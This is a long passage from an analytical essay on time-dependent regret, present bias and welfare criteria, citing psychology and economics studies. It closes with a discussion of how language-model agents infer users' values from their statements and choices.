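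The researchers also asked 24 alumni at a reunion whether they regretted having too much or too little self-control during their college breaks 40 years earlier. The alumni leaned further towards "too much" than either group of students did.

Some of these differences may reflect people's circumstances when they answered. Students just back from a break have a term ahead of them, so more study would still have helped. A year later, their grades are settled. Alumni at a reunion are among old friends, and people whose careers went badly may be less likely to attend. Neither study asked the same person about the same choice at two times.

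### Fading guilt and a lasting sense of missing out

Kivetz and Keinan explain the pattern by arguing that guilt about indulgence is strong at first but fades, while the sense of having missed out lasts. That sense may grow as people realise how many chances they have passed up. Skipping one holiday seems harmless at the time because people think they can take another next year.

Among the 63 people in the first study, average guilt about choosing pleasure was 3.4 for recent choices and 1.7 for old ones. The sense of missing out after choosing work was 2.9 for recent choices and 4.3 for old ones.

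The evidence that guilt fades over time is more consistent than the evidence that the feeling of missing out grows. In another study, 124 students read about two people, one who had eaten chocolate cake and one who had eaten fruit salad. They rated the cake eater's guilt at 3.8 if the meal was yesterday and 1.8 if it was five years ago, but their ratings of how much the fruit salad eater felt they had missed out barely changed. Few people would still regret choosing a fruit salad five years later, so these ratings probably reflect how people expect regret to work more than regret itself.

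### Asking about distant regret changes what people choose

People expect their own regrets to follow the same pattern. Keinan and Kivetz asked train travellers to imagine choosing between the two desserts and say which they would regret more. When they imagined looking back the next day, 27% said the fruit salad, compared with 78% when they imagined looking back after five years. When the question gave no date, 24% said the fruit salad, close to the next-day figure.

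In *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz (2008) tested whether anticipating regret affects real choices. They offered 122 students a lottery ticket for either a $30 drugstore voucher or a year's subscription to a nightlife and entertainment magazine. Before choosing, some students said which prize they would regret more in ten years, and others said which they would regret more the next day. The magazine was chosen by 68% of students asked about ten years, 34% of those asked about the next day, and 40% of those not asked about regret. With about 30 students in each group, the true difference between the ten-year and next-day groups could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 57 percentage points.

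In one of two further experiments on shoppers, 57 people on a bus to a mall considered which purchase they would regret, an expensive item of clothing they loved or a cheaper one that was just as useful. Some imagined looking back the next day, and others imagined looking back ten years later. After shopping, the ten-year group described 43% of their purchases as things they wanted but didn't need, compared with 26% for the next-day group. Two judges who did not know the hypothesis also rated the ten-year group's purchases as more pleasurable.

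Before Thanksgiving, Keinan and Kivetz asked students how they would feel about the holiday 40 years later, the next week or at some unspecified time. Among the 74 who answered a follow-up survey, those asked about 40 years later had spent an average of $134, compared with $93 for those asked about the next week and $63 for those given no specific time. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, but the 40-year group bought a larger share of pleasurable items.

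Remembering an old regret can also affect an unrelated choice. Among students who recalled deciding to work or study at least five years earlier, 12 of 18 took chocolate truffles over $5 in cash as a reward, compared with 2 of 20 among those who recalled deciding to enjoy themselves in the past week.

A value learner that asks about regret may change the behaviour it is meant to interpret. If it asks someone what they will regret in ten years and then sees them buy an expensive coat, the question may have caused both the answer and the purchase, so the purchase may not confirm the answer.

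### Replications and criticism

The evidence from later studies is mixed. Kastner (2014), in *Let Your Older Self Decide*, repeated the lottery online in Austria, with a concert voucher instead of the magazine. People who thought ten years ahead chose the concert more often than people who did not consider regret, but not significantly more often than people who thought one day ahead, although that difference was in the expected direction. Kastner excluded 64 of 145 participants, some for answers that suggested low motivation, and discarded a whole second sample. This makes the thesis weak support for the original result.

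*Consumption Threshold at Which Virtue Products Become Vice Products* found the opposite pattern with beer. Students expected to regret choosing non-alcoholic over alcoholic beer less when they thought ten years ahead than when they thought about the next day. Kastner notes that Kivetz and Keinan limited their claim to everyday choices in which the best option is unclear, so this result may not contradict them. But unless researchers decide in advance which choices are unclear, they can dismiss any contrary result by saying that the best option was obvious.

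Larger studies have examined a related pattern, in which people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. In the original study of 32 participants, the share more troubled by something they had not done rose from 47% for the recent past to 84% for their whole lives. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, found a smaller rise among 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum, from 42% for the past few days to 49% for their whole lives. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three further studies with weaker effects and a fourth with no effect.

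This pattern differs from the one for work and pleasure. Keinan and Kivetz point out that working and having fun are both actions, yet regret over the two moved in opposite directions. Still, the replications give reason to expect that a large study of work and pleasure would find a smaller effect than Keinan and Kivetz did.

Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020), in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, question the usual assumption that choosing pleasure is a failure of self-control. Of the participants told that a Mr A had chosen chocolate cake over fruit salad, 61.5% said he would not see this as a failure. In a second experiment, 9% thought he would see it as one when he was described as unworried about calories and sure he wouldn't regret the cake, compared with 82% when he was described as trying to cut down and sure he would regret it. The second description nearly implies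 the answer, but the basic point, that an observer needs to know someone's goals to tell whether they have lapsed, doesn't depend on the experiment.

On this account, restraint can also be a temptation. Someone whose considered goal is to enjoy life more may find it hard to stop working or to spend money, and giving in to that habit would be the failure. In *Seize the Day! Encouraging Indulgence for the Hyperopic Consumer*, Haws and Poynor (2008) developed a measure of aversion to indulgence and found that this aversion is distinct from high self-control.

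### One evening judged three times

Suppose a student stays in to revise while her friends go to a concert. If she had gone, she would have felt guilt of 4 points the next day, and the guilt would have halved every year. Staying in leaves her with a sense of missing out that remains at 2.5 points. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Kivetz and Keinan propose. When someone asks whether she chose well, she compares the two feelings:

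| When she answers | Guilt if she had gone | Missing out from staying in | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next day | 4.0 | 2.5 | "I was right to stay in" |
| A year later | 2.0 | 2.5 | "Perhaps I should have gone" |
| At seventy | Almost 0 | 2.5 | "I should have gone" |

Her answer changes after about eight months, though she learns nothing new about the concert or the exam. Her reflective endorsement therefore depends on when she is asked. A learner that treats her regret as evidence of what she values would rank revising above the concert if she were asked the next day, and the concert above revising if she were asked a year later.

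Vosgerau and colleagues list several rules that philosophers have proposed for deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences is the real one. Robert Nozick favoured the preference a person holds for most of the time. That rule would favour the student's view at seventy, since she holds it from the eighth month onwards. Jon Elster favoured the preference that can lead a person to act strategically, for example by making a commitment that limits the other preference.

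The MIT students who set themselves early deadlines were committing to work, but people also commit to pleasure. Keinan and Kivetz describe earlier research in which consumers chose luxury rewards over cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they would otherwise spend the money on necessities. This shows that some people give up money to limit their own self-restraint.

Vosgerau and colleagues count a choice as a self-control failure if the person, when choosing, expects to regret it. They don't rely on regret reported later because, they argue, people may by then justify what they did, or their goals may have changed. This test specifies when to ask people about regret, but not how far ahead they should look. The train travellers all imagined facing the choice now, and most gave one answer for the next day and the other for five years ahead.

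A learner could ask about several dates and give more weight to a judgment that stays the same across them. If the student would endorse revising at every date, the learner has a better reason to encourage it. If her answers conflict, it could tell her so and leave the decision to her.

### Sounding sensible and judging from a calm state

People may also say what they think a sensible person would say. Keinan and Kivetz argue that people find it much easier to justify choosing necessities than luxuries, both to themselves and to others. Guilt about pleasure can also come from feeling that one has broken a rule. In an experiment reported in *Atoning Past Indulgences*, recalling overeating increased people's guilt and shame but not their regret, and made them more likely to rate their behaviour as wrong. A learner that treated "I feel guilty about the cake" as equivalent to "I wish I had not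 eaten it" would confuse guilt with regret.

Direct questions may draw out regrets that people wouldn't otherwise mention. In *The Experience of Succeeding and Failing at Self-Control*, an analysis of people's own descriptions, regret appeared in 15% of accounts of failing to resist an impulse, and guilt in 16%. Some people may have felt regret without mentioning it, but these figures are a reason not to assume that every lapse causes regret.

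People who want to make a good impression might express different regrets depending on how long ago they made the choice. "I should have worked harder" sounds responsible the week after a holiday, while "I should have enjoyed life more" sounds wise in old age. When Keinan and Kivetz asked people to explain who would regret a choice between work and a vacation, 53% of explanations for a choice made 20 years ago used words such as "life", "fun" or "memory", compared with 10% for a choice made yesterday. One person wrote that "life is not all about making money", which may be a sincere insight, a familiar saying or both. The researchers checked whether participants had guessed the hypothesis, but that would not show whether participants were trying to sound wise.

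Another bias comes from judging a choice while in a different physical or emotional state from the one in which it is made. George Loewenstein argued in 1996 that people who are calm underrate how strongly what he called visceral influences, such as hunger, pain or craving, will affect them and have affected them in the past. Vosgerau and colleagues cite him for the related point that a general tendency to discount the future doesn't explain why people are tempted by food or sex but not by other things.

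A patient may ask for a stronger painkiller the night after an operation, then say a week later that she should have managed without it. Her later statement is calm and sincere, but she is no longer in the pain that gave her a reason to ask. A learner that always put calm judgments first might withhold relief the next time. Always putting judgments made in the moment first would be no better, since a smoker may overrate how much the next cigarette matters during a craving.

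The same gap can make people regret restraint too much. At seventy, the student may remember missing the concert but not how tired she was or how worried about the exam.

### Whether later regret is better informed

A defender of later regret can reply that the older woman knows more. She knows whether the exam mattered, and she can see the evening as one of hundreds she spent working. Kivetz and Keinan similarly argue that distance lets people see a pattern they can't see in a single decision.

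Knowing how things turned out can't explain the whole change, though. Among travellers who imagined looking back from five years ahead, 78% expected to regret the fruit salad, compared with 27% of those who imagined looking back the next day, and neither group knew more about the future than the other. The defender could answer that imagining a distant date helps people use what they already know, such as how little one dessert matters to their health. That is plausible, but it would show only that they were weighing the same facts differently, and the dispute is about whether the new weighting is better.

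Evidence is mixed on whether distance makes people think more abstractly. Another catalogue entry, FORRT's *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations*, records four 2026 tests that found limited evidence for this effect. Abstract thinking doesn't reliably make people favour pleasure either. Meyers-Levy, Zhu and Mehta (2014), in *When Does a Higher Construal Level Increase or Decrease Indulgence?*, note that most research links it to less indulgence, while work on hyperopia implies the opposite. They propose that the effect depends on how much people are focusing on themselves.

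People's views of their past choices can also become distorted over time. Richardson and Gilovich describe two reasons why regrets about things left undone last so long. People romanticise what would have happened, and the worries that held them back come to seem less compelling. Sometimes those worries were exaggerated, and the later view is more accurate. But people can also forget how serious a worry was, particularly if their caution prevented the harm they feared.

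A better test would use a measure other than regret. *Future-present relationship insensitivity* (2023) measured people's overall happiness in six experiments. People chose too much enjoyment now when the future mattered more than the present, and too little when it mattered less. Pushing them in the other direction made them happier overall. The right correction depended on the situation, which counts against trusting either early or late regret as a general rule.

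Researchers could test the reply directly by asking students to record each evening how tired they were, what they did and how much they enjoyed it, and by collecting the students' grades. They could ask about regret the next day and again ten years later. It would be good evidence that distance improves judgment if the later regrets matched the records better than the earlier ones did, but not if they matched an idealised version of the evenings the students had missed.

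### Why so few people wish they had saved less

Only 1.7% of the Americans in their sixties and seventies wished they had saved less since the age of 45, so the passing of time is not enough by itself to make people regret restraint.

The subject of money doesn't explain the difference by itself. Students agreed less with the statement "I should have saved more money" when thinking about the previous year's winter break than about the one that had just ended. A student who overspends during one holiday can usually recover within months, while a retiree who has saved too little may live with the shortage every day, even after the guilt has faded.

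A retiree can still use spare savings, but someone who skipped a trip with college friends can't take the same trip at seventy. This gives people a reason to regret missed experiences more than excess savings, even if both came from the same cautious habit.

The questions also differed in focus. The retirement survey covered decades of spending and saving, while Keinan and Kivetz mostly asked about a single choice and, in several studies, then asked about the pleasure people had missed. This difference may have affected what people said about vacations. Retirees who wished they had saved more money often named vacations as something they could have cut, while the students and alumni were more likely to wish they had travelled more during a break if it was long past.

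These answers came from different people, but one person could sincerely give both. She might wish she had spent less money on hotels and more time with her friends, or she might never have compared the trips with the savings. A learner given only one of her regrets could cancel her next vacation or empty her savings to pay for it. It would do better to ask which trips she would give up for a stated amount of extra retirement income.

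## Judging a person's choices by their long-run view

A woman weighing trips with her friends against retirement savings may give different answers at different ages, so anyone acting for her needs a rule for which answer counts. Many economists use the long-run criterion, which judges a person's welfare as if β were 1. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) argue for this rule but acknowledge that economists have not agreed on one.

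### Saving $50 or $41

Suppose someone will have $100 to divide between two years. Money earns no interest, δ = 1, and the utility of each year is the natural logarithm of what the person spends in it. If they plan a year ahead, both years are still in the future, so β applies to both. They choose the amount to save, s, that maximises:

β ln(100 − s) + β ln(s)

Because β multiplies both terms, it has no effect on the choice, and the best plan is to save $50. Once the first year arrives, β applies only to the second:

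ln(100 − s) + β ln(s)

This is highest when s = 100β/(1 + β). With a β of 0.7, the person saves 70/1.7, or about $41. An economist who applies the long-run criterion treats $50 as the right amount and the $9 shortfall as a mistake.

From the long-run view, spending $59 and then $41 is only as good as splitting $98.43 evenly, so the mistake costs about $1.57. If an adviser makes the person save $50 instead, the result is only as good, by the person's first-year weights, as having $98.45 to divide freely, a loss of about $1.55. The two losses are nearly equal, so whether the adviser has helped depends almost entirely on which weights we use.

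An alternative is the Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement only if the person judges it better at one or more dates and worse at none. Saving $50 fails this test because in the first year the person prefers $41. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the two criteria still often lead to the same conclusions.

Suppose a treat gives 8 points of pleasure today and takes away 10 tomorrow. A person with a β of 0.7 counts tomorrow's loss as 7, so they take the treat. If they do this two days running, the total seen from the first day is 8 + 0.7 × (8 − 10 − 10) = −0.4. Counting only effects from that day on, the total is −9 on the second day and −10 on the third. Each treat looked worthwhile when they took it, yet on all three days they would rather have skipped both treats than had both.

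O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn that a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow may not reveal present bias. Present bias concerns when people enjoy or suffer things, and someone with money in the bank doesn't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives. Such a person should take the sum that is worth more, whatever their β. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite an experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger that found present bias when people scheduled unpleasant work, but not when they chose between dated payments. Choices about effort, food or leisure are therefore better evidence of present bias than choices about cash, unless the person is short of money.

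### Why the view from a distance might deserve priority

Someone choosing next week's lunch can compare pizza and salad without smelling the pizza, which is one reason to trust the choice. But calm people can also underrate hunger and pain, as patients do when they dismiss their earlier need for a painkiller.

Another reason to judge choices by the long-run view is that it treats all periods alike. A present-biased person gives extra weight to Tuesday on Tuesday and to Wednesday on Wednesday. They can't point to anything special about either day except that it is the present when they choose.

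O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this extra weight can't be part of a steady attitude to time. If someone cared 1% more about each day than about the next, they would give a day one year away only 0.99^365, or 2.6%, of today's weight. Hardly anyone is that impatient, so even slight impatience from one day to the next must mostly reflect a special regard for the present. The preference is therefore unstable but not necessarily wrong, since a person might sincerely believe that whatever is happening now deserves extra attention.

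People also use their long-run view to govern themselves, for example by setting themselves early deadlines, or by choosing luxuries over cash that they would otherwise spend on necessities. Judging their choices by that view therefore doesn't always favour restraint.

Behavior that looks like self-control isn't always evidence of it. Someone who buys snacks in small packets at a higher unit price may be limiting how much they eat at home. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that the buyer may instead keep wrongly expecting not to want many.

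Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, raise the deeper problem that a person asked which of their two views should govern lunch would have to answer before lunch, and so from the long-run view. Trusting that answer assumes that the long-run view is the unbiased one, which is the point in dispute. A defender of the criterion therefore needs evidence from the moment of choice, such as someone saying, while ordering the pizza, that they wish they wanted the salad more.

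### Wanting to be more patient

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A first-order desire is for something in the world, such as pizza. Frankfurt gave most importance to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one they act on.

Frankfurt illustrated the idea with three drug addicts. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is.

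On this account, "I wish I were more patient" can mean two things. The speaker may want only to feel more concern for their future, or may also want that concern to determine what they spend today. Frankfurt illustrated the first kind of wish with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. Only the second kind of wish is a second-order volition to save, because it is a wish for the patient desire to prevail. Someone who saves $41 but wants the desire to save $50 to prevail resembles the unwilling addict, which supports reading their impatience as a mistake. If they are content for the desire to spend to prevail, their impatience looks more like a value.

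Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If two desires conflict, adding a third doesn't explain why the person should side with it. Suppose a woman whose parents were very frugal wishes she were more patient, but also wishes she could get rid of that wish. If higher-order desires have more authority, her second wish overrules her first, and a further wish could overrule that one. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. Watson thought this didn't explain why the commitment should have special authority.

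Watson proposed that a person's values depend on what they judge worth doing, not on which of their desires are higher-order. The woman's wish to be more patient is stronger evidence of what she values if it expresses a judgment that saving is better, for example because she wants to stop working at 60. It is weaker evidence if it is only leftover guilt that she rejects on reflection. The reason behind a wish is therefore better evidence of a person's values than the fact that the wish is about their own desires.

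Even that evidence isn't conclusive. Watson later conceded that people sometimes fully embrace doing something they don't judge to be best. For example, a person can think it would be wiser to save their money, but still book a holiday and stand by the decision.

### Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid deciding which view is the real one. Under their rule, option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They allow the circumstances of a choice, including its timing, to affect what people choose. If someone picks x in advance and y in the moment, the rule does not rank them.

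In the savings example, saving $41 is better than saving $30, and saving $50 is better than saving $60, from both points of view. If these are the only two points of view, the rule excludes saving less than about $41 or more than $50 and leaves the amounts in between unranked.

Bernheim and Taubinsky use a similar method to put limits on the value of a lunch. Suppose that before lunch, a woman considers salad as good as pizza plus $0.74. At lunchtime, she considers pizza as good as salad plus $0.49. From both points of view, she is better off with salad plus $0.50 than with pizza, and better off with pizza plus $0.75 than with salad. The method doesn't rank the two meals without added money, because she prefers salad before lunch and pizza at lunchtime.

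Bernheim and Rangel accept that people may choose better in advance, because they are free from temptation, or in the moment, because they can appreciate the reward properly. Since the pattern of choices can't show which is true, their rule sets aside a choice only for an independent reason, such as evidence that the person was confused or manipulated.

Critics can reply that the rule gives no ranking in exactly the cases where people want help. The unwilling addict has said which desire they reject, yet the rule gives both choices equal standing. But leaving the options unranked stops an adviser from presenting their own taste for thrift as the client's. Bernheim and Rangel don't rule out the long-run criterion, and they say that refining their rule can provide new ways to justify the judgments behind that criterion.

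### What would show that a choice was a mistake

Bernheim and Taubinsky set two conditions for calling a choice a mistake. First, the person must have rejected an option that they would choose over the one they took if the decision were presented differently or came with a different set of options. Second, the original choice must rest on "characterization failure", a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences given the information the person had, while the other choice must not.

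Addiction can meet both conditions. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite research on a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. Addictive drugs disrupt that system, so an addict who sees something associated with the drug expects a larger reward than they will get. This is a reason to give less weight to choices made when such cues are present, but not to impatient choices in general.

For other impatient choices, Bernheim and Taubinsky find little general evidence of misunderstanding. They prefer the neutral term "present focus" to "present bias". Ericson and Laibson use "present-focused preferences" for a broad class of models that includes present bias. Bernheim and Taubinsky note that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people on their deathbeds are said to rarely regret spending too little time at the office. They suggest that some economists' support for the long-run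 criterion may be "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their own values on others.

Bernheim and Taubinsky give people's statements a limited role for a related reason. When people choose for themselves, they weigh everything they care about to pick what is best for them, which is also an adviser's aim. When people answer a survey question about their well-being, they are trying to answer the question, and its wording may affect what they weigh. But if people admit that they overlooked or misunderstood a fact, Bernheim and Taubinsky accept this as evidence of a mistake.

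By this standard, "I had no idea I might live to 95" is evidence of a mistake if the speaker had access to information about survival. "I wish I were more patient" is not, because someone who fully understood the choice could also say it.

A supporter of the long-run criterion can reply that many impatient people do make an important mistake about what they will do later. One example is the employee with a β of 0.8 who kept putting off an afternoon of forms that she would pay $50 to avoid. Suppose the forms are worth $1,000 to her in total. If she knew that delaying today meant never doing them, she would compare $50 now with 0.8 × $1,000 = $800, and do them at once.

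Her delay is a mistake even by her own present-biased weights, so we can criticise it without setting β to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, found that when the burden of acting is immediate, a small present bias can cause severe harm only to people who are naive about it. This reply is strong for tasks that people repeatedly plan to do and then put off, but it doesn't help with someone who knows exactly what will happen and chooses the pizza anyway.

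### Whether there is a rational self to recover

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question whether removing people's mistakes would reveal consistent preferences. They argue that economists who try to remove these mistakes implicitly imagine a perfectly rational person trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have no account of how that inner person would think.

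Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) imagine a character called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe picks cream cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't determine which is better overall, he makes no error by also choosing the more prominent one. In that case, correcting Joe's reasoning would not reveal a hidden preference for fruit.

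The same problem arises in the choice between the $41 and the $50. Perfect self-control would help SuperReasoner carry out whichever plan he judged better, but it wouldn't help him decide how much weight to give the present.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting preferences without assuming an inner rational person. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how they reason. For example, a person who judges it best to save $50, intends to, and then saves $41 is inconsistent by their own standards. We can recognise the conflict without imagining a second person inside them. But they could resolve it by saving more or by giving up the intention, and consistency alone doesn't determine which.

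Infante and colleagues concede that a model with two competing systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Their objection is therefore stronger where people merely choose differently at different times than where someone has long struggled against a choice. In one experiment they cite, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack for the following week if they chose late in the afternoon. It is hard to say at which time of day they chose what they really wanted.

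They also suggest a more modest use for consistent preferences. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may need to turn the patient's conflicting past answers into a single ranking, and can do so as a practical simplification without claiming to have discovered the patient's true preferences. The designers of a value learner could likewise set β to 1 as one of the normative assumptions they openly adopt. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes the underlying decision as one between the principle that a person's welfare should not depend on context and the principle that the person's own choices should prevail.

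### Phone users who limited themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether people who say they use their phones too much will give something up to use them less. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and tracked their phone use with an app. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

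When asked about the previous three weeks, 42% said they had used their phone the right amount, 0.5% said too little, and about 57% said too much. Those who said too much wanted to cut their use by 34% on average. But only 23% were moderately or very interested in setting time limits, while 34% were not interested at all.

Allcott and colleagues then gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, with any change taking effect the next day. When participants reached a limit, most could "snooze" it to get more time, in many cases only after a delay of up to 20 minutes. Limits were optional, but in the last three weeks of the 12-week study, 78% of participants with the tool still had limits strict enough to have reduced their original use. The tool cut use of the six types of app by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

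Participants were also willing to give up money for these limits. In a series of choices between cash and the tool, they would forgo an average of $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks. About 58% would give up some money, and 20% would give up more than $10. A few participants picked at random received what they had chosen, so the choices could have real consequences.

A separate offer paid a random quarter of participants to use the apps less over three weeks, at the equivalent of $2.50 for each hour they cut. Before learning whether they would receive this bonus, participants chose between it and various fixed payments. Explaining their choices, 24% said they wanted an incentive to use their phone less, even if it might mean a smaller payment. Those who received the bonus cut their use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks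 and 12 minutes a day lower over the three weeks after that, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

### How much of the use was a self-control problem

Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of the time people spent on these apps, or about 48 minutes a day. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that summarizes the experiment, gives the share as about one-third.

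The estimate starts from the tool's effect in the first three weeks, when it cut use by about 24 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues assumed that the tool removed all temptation, which they consider conservative, since people could snooze the limits. They then allowed for habit, because using an app less now weakens the desire to use it later, which reduces use further. They estimated the strength of this effect from how slowly use recovered after the bonus ended. In their model, habit roughly doubles the reduction over the long run, from 24 to 48 minutes a day.

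The model defines a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen in advance, so it builds in the same judgment as the long-run criterion. The 31% measures the gap between what people would choose in advance and what they choose in the moment. Calling that time a mistake requires a further argument.

Bernheim and Taubinsky's standard would give a less clear result. Participants misjudged their future behaviour, but those without the bonus or the tool underestimated their use by only about 6 minutes a day, and removing that error would hardly change use in the model. Inattention to habit is more likely to count as a misunderstanding. People correctly predicted that using the apps less for a while would make them use them less afterwards. But when they knew the bonus was coming, they barely cut back in advance, even though doing so would have made it easier to earn.

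There are other reasons for caution. The participants volunteered, the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting limits. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. Under the model, the tool's effect should also grow as habits weaken, but in the experiment it shrank slightly.

### Where words and costly choices agreed

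People's statements were good evidence of who wanted help. Those who reported more signs of addiction or a stronger wish to cut back tended to set stricter limits and to give up more money for the tool and the bonus. The tool and the bonus also each improved later answers about phone addiction and well-being two to three times as much among participants who had initially reported more problems or more interest in cutting back as among the others.

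People's choices about individual apps also matched what they said. Facebook was the app people most wanted to use less, the one they restricted most and the one whose use fell most. If people didn't mean their complaints about phone use, we wouldn't expect those complaints to match their limits and payments this closely.

The agreement was weaker on how much to cut back. Averaged over everyone, including those who were satisfied, the stated ideal was to use the phone about 20% less:

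| Measure | Reduction in total daily phone use |
|---|---|
| Ideal that people stated | About 20% |
| Limits they set, applied to their original use | 53 minutes, or about 16% |
| Actual reduction with the tool | About 10 minutes, or 3% |

The first two figures are close partly because the surveys encouraged people to base their limits on their ideals. The actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people snoozed their limits and spent about 12 of the 22 minutes they saved on other apps.

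People also gave up a modest amount of money, $4.20. The tool prevented nearly eight hours of use of the six types of app over three weeks, so that comes to about 55 cents an hour. This is consistent with the model, in which overuse costs people about $4.62 over the same period. Many participants apparently did want to cut back, but the time wasn't worth much to them, whether or not they spent it on the apps.

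This evidence comes mostly from the long-run view. People stated their ideals away from the apps, set limits that began the next day and gave up money to control their later use. The agreement between their words and choices is strong evidence that they meant what they said, but it doesn't show that their judgment in advance was better than their judgment in the moment.

The snooze button could provide evidence of what people choose at the moment of use. Allcott and colleagues randomly gave a fifth of the people with the tool a version that let them snooze a limit without any delay. If someone in that group reached a limit and stopped, they made the same choice in the moment as they had the day before, so no conflict would be left open even under Bernheim and Rangel's rule. The researchers left the comparison of snooze delays for a separate paper.

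## Language-model agents given a person's words or choices

The phone study could compare people's words with their choices because participants gave a number, the percentage by which they wanted to cut their use. Most remarks people make about themselves contain no numbers. The program that inferred Alice's tastes from her walk could not use a remark such as "I took the hundred again, and I really have to stop doing that." Armstrong's learner could use it only if a designer had first written a rule that regret is evidence of reward.

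A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, can work with the remark as it stands and respond to details that matter here, such as whether a person wants to be patient now or only "from next month on". Its training text contains many judgments about regret and temptation, including novels, advice columns and arguments about whether a friend was foolish to spend a bonus. It can learn from them, without anyone having to list the exceptions, that "I have to stop doing that" usually follows a lapse and that praise for an aunt's present may be mere politeness.

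When an agent built on a language model decides what a user "really" wants, it brings normative assumptions that nobody wrote down. It also comes close to the definition of values that Armstrong distrusted, in which values are whatever machine learning extracts from a mass of human statements.

### Whose judgments a model absorbs

Attitudes to waiting differ between countries. In *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), 69% of Japanese participants chose later income over earlier income, compared with 42% of Americans. A model that learned from one group's writing how much impatience is normal could misjudge a member of the other.

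*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much money a user should accept for waiting an extra hour, changing only the user's country. The models' average price was $12.20 for users in European countries and $7.50 for users in African ones. In two of the models, average income accounted for more than 80% of the variation between countries. Survey scores for patience accounted for less than 30% in every model. This evidence is indirect, because the price of an hour depends on wages as well as patience. Still, it suggests that some models' answers depend more on how much people in a country earn than on how willing they are to wait.

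Printed advice may favour patience, since much of the advice about money is to save. But other advice is to avoid working too much and enjoying life too little, and it is hard to tell from outside a model which has more influence on it.

The models' own choices don't settle this. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, cite earlier work in which GPT-4 discounted more steeply than people. Even a model that always waited for the larger sum might just be comparing interest rates.

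Researchers can also introduce a preference for patience through their tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a scoring guide for advice on choices between immediate pleasure and a "clearly better long-term outcome". The user describes both options neutrally. A response gets the best score for clearly recommending the long-term option, a middling score for presenting both sides without a recommendation, and the worst score for enthusiastically recommending the pleasure. This scoring is reasonable if the user would agree that the long-term outcome is better. But someone who sincerely gives the present extra weight might disagree, and it is impossible to tell from the neutral question whether this user does.

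Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, make a similar assumption in 250 scenarios. In each, the user's long-term objective is their "genuine" goal, and their immediate wish is a conflicting preference. GPT-4o wrote the detailed scenarios from instructions that contained this distinction. The scenarios leave out people like Keinan and Kivetz's alumni, whose considered wish might be to have worked less and travelled more.

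Commercial pressure could push models the other way. *Position* (2026), which calls for developers to optimise language models for people's well-being, warns that a safe and broadly aligned model can still be optimised for short-term engagement. A model's bias toward or against patience may therefore come from its training text, later training or the tests its developers chose, and a user can't easily tell which.

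### Thirteen choices or a written instruction

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two sources of evidence directly. They asked American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants had to spend at least a minute writing and could see their earlier choices as they did. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Their bonus could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

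The analysis covered 267 people. For each of them, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model at the time. One agent saw only the person's first 13 choices and the other saw only the written instructions. Both then predicted the 13 new choices:

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
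| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The agent got about 0.4 more questions right out of 13 when given the person's choices than when given their instructions, a small but statistically clear difference. With no information about the person (first row), it was right 65% of the time, partly because nearly everyone chose the same answer to some of the questions. Instructions raised that by 6 percentage points and choices by 9.

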